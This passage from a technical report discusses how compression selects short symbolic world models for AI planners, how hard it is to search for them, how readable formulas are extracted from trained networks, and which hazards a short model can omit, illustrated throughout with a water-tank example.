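Here |P| is the program's length, and the second term is the expected length of the data X given the program. They call the length of the selected program the data's epiplexity. It measures the structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract, and the second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

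Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so 8 bits specify the rule. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, and under rule 30 they learned nothing. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more training, so the data had much higher epiplexity than under the other two, although all three rules take 8 bits to specify.

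A second experiment with rule 54 shows why the selected model can be much longer than the law. Some patterns in the automaton travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network without enough computation to apply the law step by step can still predict fairly well by learning these patterns, but that takes a longer description. The description grew as the researchers allowed more computation, up to a threshold. Past it, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the description suddenly became much shorter.

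A shortest-description search for an environment model could therefore miss a simple law that takes too long to run. Weather follows known physical equations, but simulating every molecule of air is impossible. Allowing more computing time would sometimes make the selected model easier to read. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon because more computing usually reveals more structure in natural data, which makes the selected model longer.

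Predicting can also require a longer program than simulating. The tank program is short because it keeps track of whether the valve is stuck. A model given only the levels has to infer this from their history. The inference is easy for one valve, but for a plant with many hidden faults it could take more code than the simulator. A reviewer might prefer to read the simulator and leave the inference to a general algorithm, if there is time to run one.

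The researchers estimate epiplexity from training runs, so their estimates depend on how well the networks learn. By these estimates, text contains more structure than chess games, and small images contain the least, because over 99% of their information is unpredictable detail. The estimates also tend to grow with the amount of data. So for a rich environment, the program that gives the shortest total description may be long in any notation.

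### What would make compression select symbols?

The simplest addition is a language that cannot express a large network. It would have to exclude both long lists of fitted numbers and training procedures. Banning the functions that networks use would achieve little, since the earlier formula for planetary orbits was a one-unit network written with tanh. Limiting the number of fitted constants would be more effective and would still allow the tiny networks that people can prove correct.

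Developers could instead cap the model's size. The cap must apply to the model that makes the predictions, including its weights, because a prequential code doesn't transmit the weights and could therefore satisfy a cap on the transmitted message. A larger penalty on each bit of the model would only delay the switch to a network. If a network saves a fixed number of bits per reading, enough readings will outweigh any finite penalty, whereas a cap stays in force however much data arrives. The selected model could still be a formula of nested exponentials, so the developers would also need to restrict the language in which models are written.

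How much accuracy this gives up depends on the environment. For the tank, the loss is the 0.02 cm a minute that the square root misses. In the tests by Otte and colleagues, cutting formulas from about 27 nodes to 11 raised the error by roughly a fifth. For ACAS Xu, trees 40 times the size of the network were too large for a person to read and still gave at least three times as many wrong recommendations. For Wikipedia, the best compressor without a network needed 30% more space than the small Transformer, and it is not a readable model of the text either.

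Developers could recover some of the lost accuracy by adding a small network to the readable model and limiting how much it can change the prediction. For the tank, the program would predict the next level and the network could adjust it by at most 0.1 cm. If the real level never differs from the program's prediction by more than that, lowering the pump's cap from 5 to 4.9 cm a minute keeps the proof that the tank never overflows valid, without anyone having to understand the network's weights.

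## How hard is it to find a short model?

Size caps and restricted languages determine which models compression may select. Finding the shortest of them is a separate problem, and no method can solve it for all data when the models are written in a general-purpose language.

### Why nobody can compute the shortest program

Suppose someone wrote a Python function K(x) that always returned the length, in bits, of the shortest Python program that outputs x. Another program could then use it:

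```
for x in all_texts_by_length():
    if K(x) > 1000000:
        print(x)
        break
```

The loop must stop eventually, because there are infinitely many texts but only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. The program then prints a text that no program of up to a million bits can output. But this program, including the code for K, might take only 50,000 bits, which is a contradiction. If the code for K takes more than a million bits, adding zeros to the threshold restores the contradiction, since each zero lengthens the program by 8 bits and makes the threshold ten times higher. So the function K cannot exist.

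One way to look for a shorter model is to run every shorter program and check whether it outputs the data. This search can keep finding shorter programs, but it generally can't confirm that one is the shortest, because some programs run forever and no general test can tell these from programs that are merely slow.

A time limit makes the problem solvable in principle. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a standard version, in which the task is to decide whether some program of at most s bits outputs the data within t steps. Trying every program would work, but the tank program is 2,000 bits long, and the number of candidates at that length has 603 digits.

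Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that any fast method can always find a short program when one exists. Suppose the pump's controller picks each setting with a cipher and a secret 128-bit key. A short program containing the cipher, the key and a counter would reproduce all the settings, so a fast method that always found such programs would break the cipher. Goldberg and colleagues note that the most general learning problems are intractable if common cryptographic assumptions hold, and that more restricted problems are more likely to have efficient solutions.

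### Hardness results for restricted cases

Several restricted versions of the problem of finding a short model are NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and packing. Most researchers believe no such method exists. NP-hardness describes how the worst cases behave as they grow, so particular cases can still be easy.

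*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that result by turning an NP-hard number puzzle into a symbolic regression problem. The puzzle is to decide whether adding copies of given numbers can produce a target. With 6, 9 and 20, one can make 44 as 6 + 9 + 9 + 20, but one can't make 43. The puzzle for 44 becomes a dataset with one row, where x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 44, and formulas may use only addition. Finding a formula that fits exactly, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₂ + x₃, solves the puzzle, so finding one is also NP-hard in general. Allowing a fitted constant doesn't make the problem easier, because adding a second row of zeros forces the constant to be zero.

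This proof uses one or two rows of data, many variables and no penalty on length. The tank's drain is the opposite case, with many noisy readings, one variable and a strong preference for short formulas. If developers cap formulas at ten nodes, the number of possible formulas is fixed, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of readings. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) says the earlier proof has a notable limitation and gives another, also a worst-case result, based on a hard problem about connecting points in a graph.

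E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest finite automaton consistent with a set of examples is NP-hard. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, such as the relief valve working or being stuck, and moves between them as inputs arrive. Gold's result applies to a learner with a fixed log, but Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can find the smallest automaton efficiently if it can test inputs of its choice and gets a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. An agent that can experiment may therefore have an easier problem than one that only reads logs.

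For general programs, *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that finding the shortest efficient program that fits labelled examples is NP-hard. The proof uses randomness to convert one problem into another. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) strengthens this result. It shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where a program of length s gives the right label almost always from cases where even programs many times as long do little better than guessing. The problem therefore stays hard even if we settle for a program that is roughly the shortest and usually right. But the proof constructs special sets of examples, and it doesn't show that the log of an ordinary pumping station is one of the hard cases.

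The strict form of minimum message length is hard for a different reason, which is that it requires choosing a whole codebook at once, grouping possible datasets under shared estimates so that the average message is as short as possible. Graham Farr and Chris Wallace showed in 2002 that this problem is NP-hard in general, although they found a fast method for estimating a single probability, such as the valve's chance of working. The difficulty has little effect in practice because analysts use approximations, such as the parameter spacing √(12/I).

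### Counting the formulas

The number of possible formulas is a more immediate obstacle. Take a language with two symbols that can end a branch (the variable x and a fitted constant θ), one that takes a single argument (1/x), and five that take two (+, −, ×, ÷ and powers). Let T(k) be the number of expression trees with k nodes. Then T(1) = 2 and

T(k) = T(k−1) + 5 × [T(1)T(k−2) + T(2)T(k−3) + … + T(k−2)T(1)]

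The first term counts trees with 1/x at the top. The rest counts trees with a two-argument symbol at the top, summed over every way of dividing the remaining nodes between its branches. For three nodes, this gives 2 + 5 × 2 × 2 = 22.

| Nodes | Expression trees |
|---|---|
| 4 | 62 |
| 7 | 16,302 |
| 10 | 3.4 million |
| 13 | 966 million |
| 20 | about 600 trillion |
| 27 | about 4 × 10²⁰ |

For long formulas, each extra node multiplies the count by about 7.3. The most accurate version of RASR, the pretrained equation generator described earlier, returns formulas that average 27 nodes. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) considers the longest formula in a standard physics benchmark, which has 40 nodes. Even with the shape of its tree fixed, there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label the nodes. Checking them all at a billion per second would take over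 4 million billion years.

Many trees represent the same function, so there are fewer functions to test than trees. Bartlett and colleagues generated 5.2 million trees of up to ten nodes in this language, including some variants that the count above omits. After removing duplicates, they had 134,234 functions, of which 119,861 had constants to fit. But finding duplicates takes a lot of computation. Desmond (2026), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, added square roots, squares, exponentials and logarithms to the language, and got 56 million candidate trees at nine nodes. Generating them took about 20 CPU-hours (hours of work by one processor core), but removing duplicates took several days on tens of cores.

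### How far systematic search reaches

Exhaustive search misses no formula within its limits, provided that it fits the constants properly. According to Desmond's 2025 review, the usual limit is about ten nodes. A search of that size takes around 200 CPU-hours, and even far more computing would add only about one node. A planned new version should reach about 13 nodes and handle several variables. The tank's full formula has 12 nodes and three variables, so it would be just within that version's limits.

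Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression*, save space by letting a formula reuse its parts. Written as a tree, x⁴ + x³ needs five operations. The equivalent x²(x² + x) needs only three if x² is calculated once and used twice. Their program samples the layouts of such formulas at random and tries every combination of operations in each layout. For one variable and one constant, the number of layouts with up to n intermediate steps is

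2(n + 3) × [3 × 4 × … × (n + 2)]²

There are 43,200 three-step layouts and about 102 million five-step layouts. The program samples at most 200,000, or about 0.2% of the five-step layouts. It missed sin(x) + sin(x² + x) because the right layout was not in its sample, although it found the longer x⁴ + x³ + x² + x.

The program also looks for useful new variables to help it reach longer formulas. For example, defining z = x₁/x₂ turns (x₁x₂² + x₁)/x₂ into x₁x₂ + z. On ten problems with one variable, the version with new variables recovered every formula in an average of 26 seconds. The basic version recovered 80% in 389 seconds, and exhaustive search recovered 50% in 1,294 seconds. Some targets, such as a polynomial with six powers of x, were probably too long for the exhaustive search.

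### Searching without trying everything

*Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) describes a choice between searching all of an incomplete space of formulas and searching part of a nearly complete one. Most practical methods do the second.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues explain that genetic search relies on the assumption that formulas that fit well already contain parts of the right answer. When they don't, the search can settle on a poor formula, and the chance that it misses the best one is unknown. Bartlett and colleagues tested this on 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. Their exhaustive search found the exact formula, with seven nodes. Two genetic programs, PySR and DataModeler, missed it after ten hours on 24 cores. Their results were the same at five hours, so a result that has stopped changing may not be the best one. Desmond reports a later run in which Operon found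 the curve, but in a form with 11 nodes.

A pretrained generator such as RASR works well only if its training examples resemble the new problem. Otte and colleagues trained it on formulas that had at most five one-argument operations, such as sines and roots, before simplification. RASR may never generate a law with a very different structure, even if that law is short.

Language models can use background knowledge to find a 250-character tank program that no enumeration would reach, but they can't guarantee that it is the shortest. In a test for *FrontierCS* (2025), GPT-5, which is weaker than current models, produced a formula of size 19 for a wavy surface, while a human expert using symbolic regression tools found one of size 12.

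### What the search costs

The table compares some reported computing costs. The tasks and machines differ, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Cost before seeing the data | Cost for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, ten nodes, one variable | None | About 200 CPU-hours |
| Symbolic regression in SRBench 2.0 | None for most methods | Up to 7 hours on one core |
| RASR | About 620 GPU-hours | 133 seconds, with one GPU |
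| LSTM on the two-tank benchmark | None | A minute to an hour |

RASR takes about 71 hours on eight large GPUs and 14 hours on four smaller ones up front. Spread over 1,000 datasets, that is 37 GPU-minutes each. Reusing a list of formulas also cuts the time for exhaustive search by more than half.

Training a small neural predictor takes little computation by comparison. For the tank network with 1,474 weights, 100 passes through 10,000 readings take about 9 billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Training can also use gradients. A small change in a weight changes the error slightly, so the optimiser can calculate which direction reduces the error. Replacing a square root with a sine provides no such gradient, because there is no operation halfway between them. The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights and readings, while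 the computation needed for enumeration multiplies with every added node.

Data can be harder to get than computing power. PoE-World learned from far less play than the PPO networks did, but its language model had already been trained on a huge amount of text. The cost of that training is shared by all the language model's users.

### The shortest model found

In practice, the selected model is the shortest one the search found, so a reviewer who sees an odd term cannot assume that the data required it. Aldeia notes that genetic search leaves redundant parts in formulas, which make them longer without making them more accurate. Operon's version of the bell curve has four more nodes than necessary, and a reviewer could waste time trying to work out what they mean.

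Deleting the odd term and refitting the rest is a useful test, but it can mislead. Suppose friction in a long outlet pipe changes the tank's drain law to 0.5h^0.55, and the engineer again takes 100 readings with errors of 0.1 cm. A search that builds formulas by adding terms might return roughly 0.54√h + 0.01h. This formula has a total description length of about 23 nats, excluding the noise that every model has to encode. Deleting the linear term and refitting raises the total to 55, so the term looks necessary. But θ₁h^θ₂ has no linear term and takes only 19 nats. The square root did need a correction, but the linear term was only the one this search found, and a reviewer might look for a second leak to explain it.

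Repeated searches can also return different models, because most methods make random choices. If each run had a 5% chance of finding the best formula, there would still be a 21% chance that 30 independent runs all missed it, and nobody knows the real chance in advance. Some runs return nothing usable. Otte and colleagues count 26 failures in 30 runs of Operon on a crime dataset with 47 rows. Agreement between runs is only limited evidence that they have found the best formula, because runs of the same program share its assumptions and can all miss the same formula.

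Reviewers can check part of the search themselves. Bartlett and colleagues suggest searching small formulas exhaustively and checking whether the faster method finds the same best ones. If it misses them, its longer formulas deserve little trust. A reviewer who finds a shorter description can prove that it is shorter with one calculation. Failing to find one proves nothing unless the search was exhaustive within stated limits.

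## Can a readable model be extracted from a trained neural network?

Small networks take little compute to train, so developers could train one for accuracy first and then look for a short description of what it has learned. The network can make this search easier because developers can look for a description of one part of it at a time.

### Fitting formulas to a network's parts

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) build a network whose parts have separate jobs, train the whole network on data, fit a formula to each part's inputs and outputs, and replace the parts with the formulas. For interacting objects, they use a graph network. Its edge function takes a pair of connected objects and outputs a list of numbers called a message. Its node function takes the sum of the messages that reach an object and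 predicts how the object will change. In a plant with connected tanks, a message might describe the flow through a pipe, and the node function would turn the total flow into a change in a tank's level.

Splitting the network this way makes the search much smaller. If each of the two functions could be any of a billion formulas, a direct search for the complete law must consider a billion billion combinations. Once the network has learned the two functions, two separate searches cover only two billion in total.

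Cranmer and colleagues tested the method on simulated particles with known forces. How closely the messages matched the forces depended on how tightly the messages were constrained. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the main message numbers barely matched the true force when each message had 100 numbers (R² = 0.004). With only two numbers per message, the R² was 0.993. A penalty on large messages worked nearly as well for this force (0.990) but failed for electrically charged particles (0.004).

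From the restricted networks, symbolic regression recovered many of the true laws. In one three-dimensional test it returned

(0.021 Δx m₂ − 0.077 Δy m₂) / r³

where Δx and Δy are distances along two axes and m₂ is the other particle's mass. This is a mixture of two components of an inverse-square force. It has r³ instead of r² because Δx/r gives the direction, so a reader needs some physics to recognise the law.

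In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) turned the method into general-purpose software. It recovered all four force laws they tried, while symbolic regression on the raw particle data failed. They warn that a network without a suitable structure may spread one function over several parts, in which case a formula fitted to any single part describes only a fragment of the function.

### Turning a small network into code

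Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract programs instead of formulas. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state made of a few numbers. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that makes no mistakes in testing.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
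3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce how the labels change, and insert them into a Python template.

In a network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, so two bits are enough to label them. MIPS tries all 24 ways to assign the labels and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. With those labels, one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry, as in addition by hand. The researchers then used a proof tool to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

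Choosing the shortest program helped here, but the second step also matters. For a task that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without the second step produced a program with lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190` and the output `-d+483`. This program is hard to read because it follows the network's own way of storing the numbers. With the second step, the program keeps the last five numbers in five variables and adds them.

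MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS would probably solve a smaller share if those tasks were counted. It failed on some tasks that need only a few lines of code, such as tracking the largest number so far or checking that parentheses balance. In some failures, the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of in clusters. A water level is also continuous, so MIPS would need changes before it could extract the tank program.

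### Translating learned variables

A network that learns from video also forms its own variables. In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) tried to make those variables more familiar. Their system, TIDE, uses video of a physical system to estimate how many variables are needed to describe it, then compresses each pair of frames into that many numbers. Training favors variables that describe the system accurately, follow simple rules, and change smoothly over time, as Zhang and colleagues expect of the variables people use.

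The researchers then used symbolic regression to express the learned variables in terms of standard ones. For a pendulum at angle θ, one learned variable was

z₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

Across the single-pendulum variables, such formulas had a mean squared error of 0.006. For an earlier method without the smoothness requirement, the error was 0.34, and no formula captured its variables. However, the translation of z₀ alone has 22 nodes, and the rule that predicts its next value is still a neural network. The translation also requires already knowing the standard variables. TIDE can process videos of a lava lamp or a flame, but these have no standard variables, so Zhang and colleagues could not check its variables in the same way.

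### The orbit experiment

All of these methods assume that the network has learned something with a short description. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets moving under Newton's laws, and recorded the positions either weekly or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

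Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force instead of a position, reasoning that a network that already used Newton's mechanics should learn the new task from few examples. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

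Next, they trained it to output the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression to relate its answers to the masses and the distance. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Force law implied by the network |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
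| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three do not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in every sample, so the search itself could find it.

Missing information may explain part of the failure, because a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. But in the test on our own solar system, the researchers had scaled the forces on each planet so that its mass made no difference. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, and the implied law was still wrong (m₁/e^r).

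Symbolic regression returns some formula for any data, so the strange formulas show that no sensible short law fitted the network's answers, not that the network follows those formulas. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses different rules of thumb in different situations. The experiment tests how the network adapts to a new task, so it provides only indirect evidence about how the network predicts positions.

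Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such a network might learn instead. After further training to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, networks often produced a wrong board that still had the same legal next moves as the true one. The networks seem to have kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest. A planner that used such a model to count each player's pieces could get the wrong count.

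### Does different training help?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the rounding. The network starts with an unrelated set of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins and has to learn which bins are neighbours. It learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 between the coordinates read from it and the true ones. Without accurate positions, it cannot calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

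The rounding also destroys information. Each bin's width is 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The Sun's gravity bends the Earth's path by about that much in a week, so three rounded weekly positions reveal little about the force.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks unrounded coordinates from simpler simulations with one planet and a fixed star. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. The table shows how well a linear formula could predict two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal numbers, measured by R².

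| Past positions | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 past positions, the network appears to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, much as Kepler did. Given only two, it calculates something very close to Newton's gravitational force. This is to be expected, because a planet's next position is roughly where it would be if it kept moving in a straight line, plus a correction proportional to the force. A network given only two positions can hardly predict accurately without computing that correction.

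Training choices therefore change the result, but a developer who selected by accuracy would choose the wrong network for this purpose. The network with 100 positions predicted better because using many positions reduces the effect of errors in any one of them. However, it learned the ellipses, which stop being correct when, for example, another planet passes close by. Liu and colleagues also point out that their method finds only quantities that a researcher thinks to look for, and that they did not extract an equation.

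### Description length inside a network

Other researchers apply description length to a network's internal workings. A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing between autoencoders by the length of this description. If L₀ features out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, one token takes at most about

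L₀ (B + log₂ D)

One autoencoder trained on the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. Listing the active features and their strengths, at 7 bits per strength, takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly takes 5,376. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active feature at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006. The autoencoder's description is the shortest of the three with either figure, although it accounts for only 93% of the variance in the activations. Its bit count also leaves out the dictionary, whose 25,000 entries a reviewer would have to read for a single layer.

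Autoencoders are usually trained with a reward for having few active features, which can split concepts unhelpfully. Suppose a tank's pump runs 10% of the time and its valve is open 10% of the time, independently. An autoencoder could use one feature for each, or three features for pump only, valve only, and both together. With three features, fewer are active on average (0.19 against 0.20), but the description is slightly longer (0.954 bits against 0.938). Choosing the shorter description therefore gives the two features that a person would choose. If the pump and the valve always operated together, the same rule would merge them into one feature, just as it would merge a drain and a valve into one library function.

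Similarly, for images of handwritten digits, the shortest description at the same level of error used features that looked like pen strokes. Autoencoders with more active features learned small fragments, and those with fewer learned whole digits. But Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people be able to understand each feature without considering the others, which does not follow from compression.

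Autoencoders describe the numbers passing through a network, not the weights that transform them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method that splits the weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, and those in use on any one input should have a short description. The simplest kind is a rank-one matrix, in which the weight between input i and unit j is the product UᵢVⱼ. The first layer of the small tank network has 1,280 weights connecting 20 inputs to 64 units. A rank-one component of that layer needs only 84 numbers, 20 to specify what it responds to and 64 to specify where it sends the result. If three components were enough for a typical reading, a reviewer would have 252 numbers to look at.

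*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, then uses description length to decide which pieces from different matrices belong together. A setting called α controls how heavily the method counts the length of the matrices a person has to inspect. The paper states its assumption that longer descriptions are harder to understand. In the 2025 method, setting α to zero merges all the components back into the original network, which is the same failure as a world model with a single concept for everything.

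### How much of a language model can formulas replace?

Tan and colleagues measured how much accuracy a language model loses when formulas replace some of its parts. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, each containing a feed-forward block that transforms the activations. They reduced a block's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8, then fitted one formula to each output. Replacing the block that mattered least raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.444. Replacing four blocks raised it by up to 3 points, which means the model needs about 10% more bits to encode the same text. Most of the loss came from reducing the inputs and outputs, and the formulas added little.

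The other 24 blocks and all the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, remained neural. The 32 variables in the formulas are unnamed statistical mixtures of activations, so a reviewer could read the formulas and still not know what they are about. The formulas describe the network only partially and approximately, whereas MIPS reproduced some small networks exactly.

### Would a network's concepts match ours?

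*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a post on AI alignment, argues that the environment models inside advanced AI systems will be easier to read than the rest of the network. Its first reason is the natural abstractions idea, which also supports Ruthenis's agenda. If the world determines which concepts are efficient, networks should converge on concepts that people recognise. Its second reason is that a system's planner might need any fact in the model, so it must have access to all of them. Facts would then need a consistent format, and a person who worked out the format could read the whole model at once.

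The post acknowledges contrary evidence. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but did not mention it when asked about Rome. Likewise, an edit to a fact about cheese did not carry over to particular cheeses. The post suggests that a unified store of facts may exist but be hard to find, or may appear only in more capable systems.

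The Othello results are also evidence against convergence, because those networks did not reliably keep track of the whole board, which is the obvious human concept. The orbit networks trained by Liu and colleagues are more encouraging, since forces and ellipses are both familiar concepts. But they show that a network can use a different human concept from the one a reviewer expects, and that the two concepts can lead to different predictions in new situations.

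Researchers have started to build tools for examining such networks. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) note in *One Lens, Many Worlds* that most existing tools are designed for language models and don't handle actions or predicted futures. Their software, WorldModelLens, gives several families of neural environment models a common interface. A reviewer can use it to record a model's internal numbers, change some of them, and rerun the predicted future to see the effect.

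For the tank, a reviewer could run a network on two histories that both end with the level at 85 and the pump at 6. The network predicts 82.4 if the valve works and 86.4 if it is stuck. The reviewer then copies some of the network's internal numbers from the working-valve run into the stuck-valve run. If the prediction drops from 86.4 to 83.4, those numbers carry three quarters of the valve's effect, and the reviewer has found where the network represents the valve without needing a formula for it.

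The software adds about 12% to the time each step takes even when no analysis is running, so developers could leave it on while the model is in use. However, Challagundla and colleagues demonstrate the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, a network that predicts missing parts of images and takes no actions. It is still unclear how much developers can learn from the tools about models that agents use to plan.

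### Which model does the planner run?

Extraction produces a second model, whose predictions can differ from the network's. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the density of dark matter clumps relative to their surroundings, leaving the densest 20% of clumps out of the training data. They then extracted a formula from the network.

| | Error on training data | Error on the densest clumps |
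|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula models unfamiliar clumps more accurately than the network does, so it is a poor guide to how the network behaves on them. A reviewer who read only the formula would not learn that the network's error more than doubles there. Tan and colleagues found a similar result with the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of moving air. On 200 new trajectories, the extracted formulas predicted much better than the network they came from.

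Disagreements of this kind matter more when a planner uses the network. Suppose a tank network agrees with an extracted program to within 0.1 cm on every logged reading, but the log has no levels above 90 with the pump at full. The network might wrongly predict that the level will fall there, and the planner may well choose actions because of that error. The reviewer would find no sign of the error in the program. As with the missing rule in the war game, tests should therefore include states that the planner reaches.

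Developers can avoid the problem by having the planner run the extracted model. Extraction becomes another way to search for a symbolic model, and reviewers read the same rules that the planner uses, including any mistakes. SymTorch can do this partially, by permanently replacing one part of a network with a formula. Further training of the remaining parts can recover some accuracy, but it can also change the meaning of the numbers that enter the formula, so reviewers would have to check again what those numbers mean.

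If the network is much more accurate than the extracted program, developers may prefer to keep the network. The program could still help them set a limit on the pump that the planner cannot override. The limit would protect the tank as long as the program describes the tank correctly, even where it doesn't match the network.

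## What could a reviewer miss in a short model, and can proofs catch it?

A reviewer can understand every line of a planner's model and still miss a hazard that the model leaves out. Even when nothing is missing, the model's behavior can be hard to predict from reading it. Computer-checked proofs help a lot with predicting behavior, but much less with finding omissions.

### Hazards too rare to pay for a rule

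In the tank program, the relief valve sticks at random, about once in 10,000 openings. Suppose the real cause is dirt that settles on the valve while it is idle, so that it sticks whenever it has stayed shut for more than a week. One more line would make the program predict this:

```
if idle > 168: stuck=True
```

Here `idle` is the number of hours since the valve last opened. At 8 bits per character, the line takes 200 bits, ignoring the code that counts the hours.

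Without this line, the program gives each sticking a probability of 1 in 10,000, so encoding one takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. The program also pays a tiny amount at every opening where the valve works, which adds up to 1.4 bits over 10,000 openings. The new line predicts every sticking exactly, so it saves 14.7 bits each time. After 10 events it would save 147 bits, less than its own length, and compression rejects it. After 14 events it would save 206 bits, and compression accepts it. (A single event is enough only when the model treats sticking as impossible, as in the earlier example where the prediction was off by 40 standard deviations.)

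If the valve opens ten times a day, recording 14 events takes about 38 years. Until then, the model has the right overall failure rate, so comparing that rate with the log won't reveal the error. But the planner would use a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking for the first opening after a two-week shutdown, when the valve is certain to stick. Pooling data helps if other tanks follow the same rule. A plant with 300 such tanks would record 14 events in about seven weeks, and the model would have to state the rule only once.

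Another remedy is to weight the data by harm. The search would then minimise

L(H) + Σ wᵢ L(Dᵢ|H)

where wᵢ is large for dangerous events. With a weight of 100, a single sticking counts for about 1,330 bits, so the rule about idle time enters at once. Unfortunately, so can a false rule. If the level happened to be 83.27 when the valve stuck, `if level==83.27: stuck=True` takes only 216 bits and fits the event just as well. The weight makes the event count for more without providing any information about its cause. It also distorts the failure rate, because the rate that minimises the weighted total is about 1 in 100. Developers can fix the distortion by using the weights only to choose rules and then estimating the rates from unweighted data, but the false rules remain.

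Information from outside the log is more useful. Engineers keep lists of the ways valves fail. If the model's language already had a symbol for "sticks after standing idle", the rule might take 60 bits instead of 200, and five events would be enough.

Developers can also protect the tank without knowing the cause. The earlier proof that the level never passes 100 with the pump capped at 5 holds even if the valve sticks at any time and for any reason. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution. They want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen. But if a failure has never occurred and nobody has thought of it, neither reading the model nor proving things about it will reveal it.

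### Rival models that agree on the data

Suppose the engineer's 100 drain readings come only from levels between 40 and 60 cm, and the formula language has powers but no square root. The table compares two formulas for the drain. Lengths are in nats and leave out the noise that every model must encode.

| Formula | Structure | Parameters | Misfit | Total | Drain at 100 cm (cm/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
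| θ₁ + θ₂h | 6.9 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 5.3 |
| θ₁h^θ₂ | 6.9 | 11.3 | 0 | 18.2 | 5.0 |

Compression selects the straight line, although the power law is the true one. Their predictions differ by at most about 0.01 cm within the logged range, but by 0.3 cm at 100 cm, which is enough to matter for safety. One can prove that a pump limit of 5.3 prevents an overflow under the straight line, but a pump running at 5.3 with the valve stuck would overflow the real tank.

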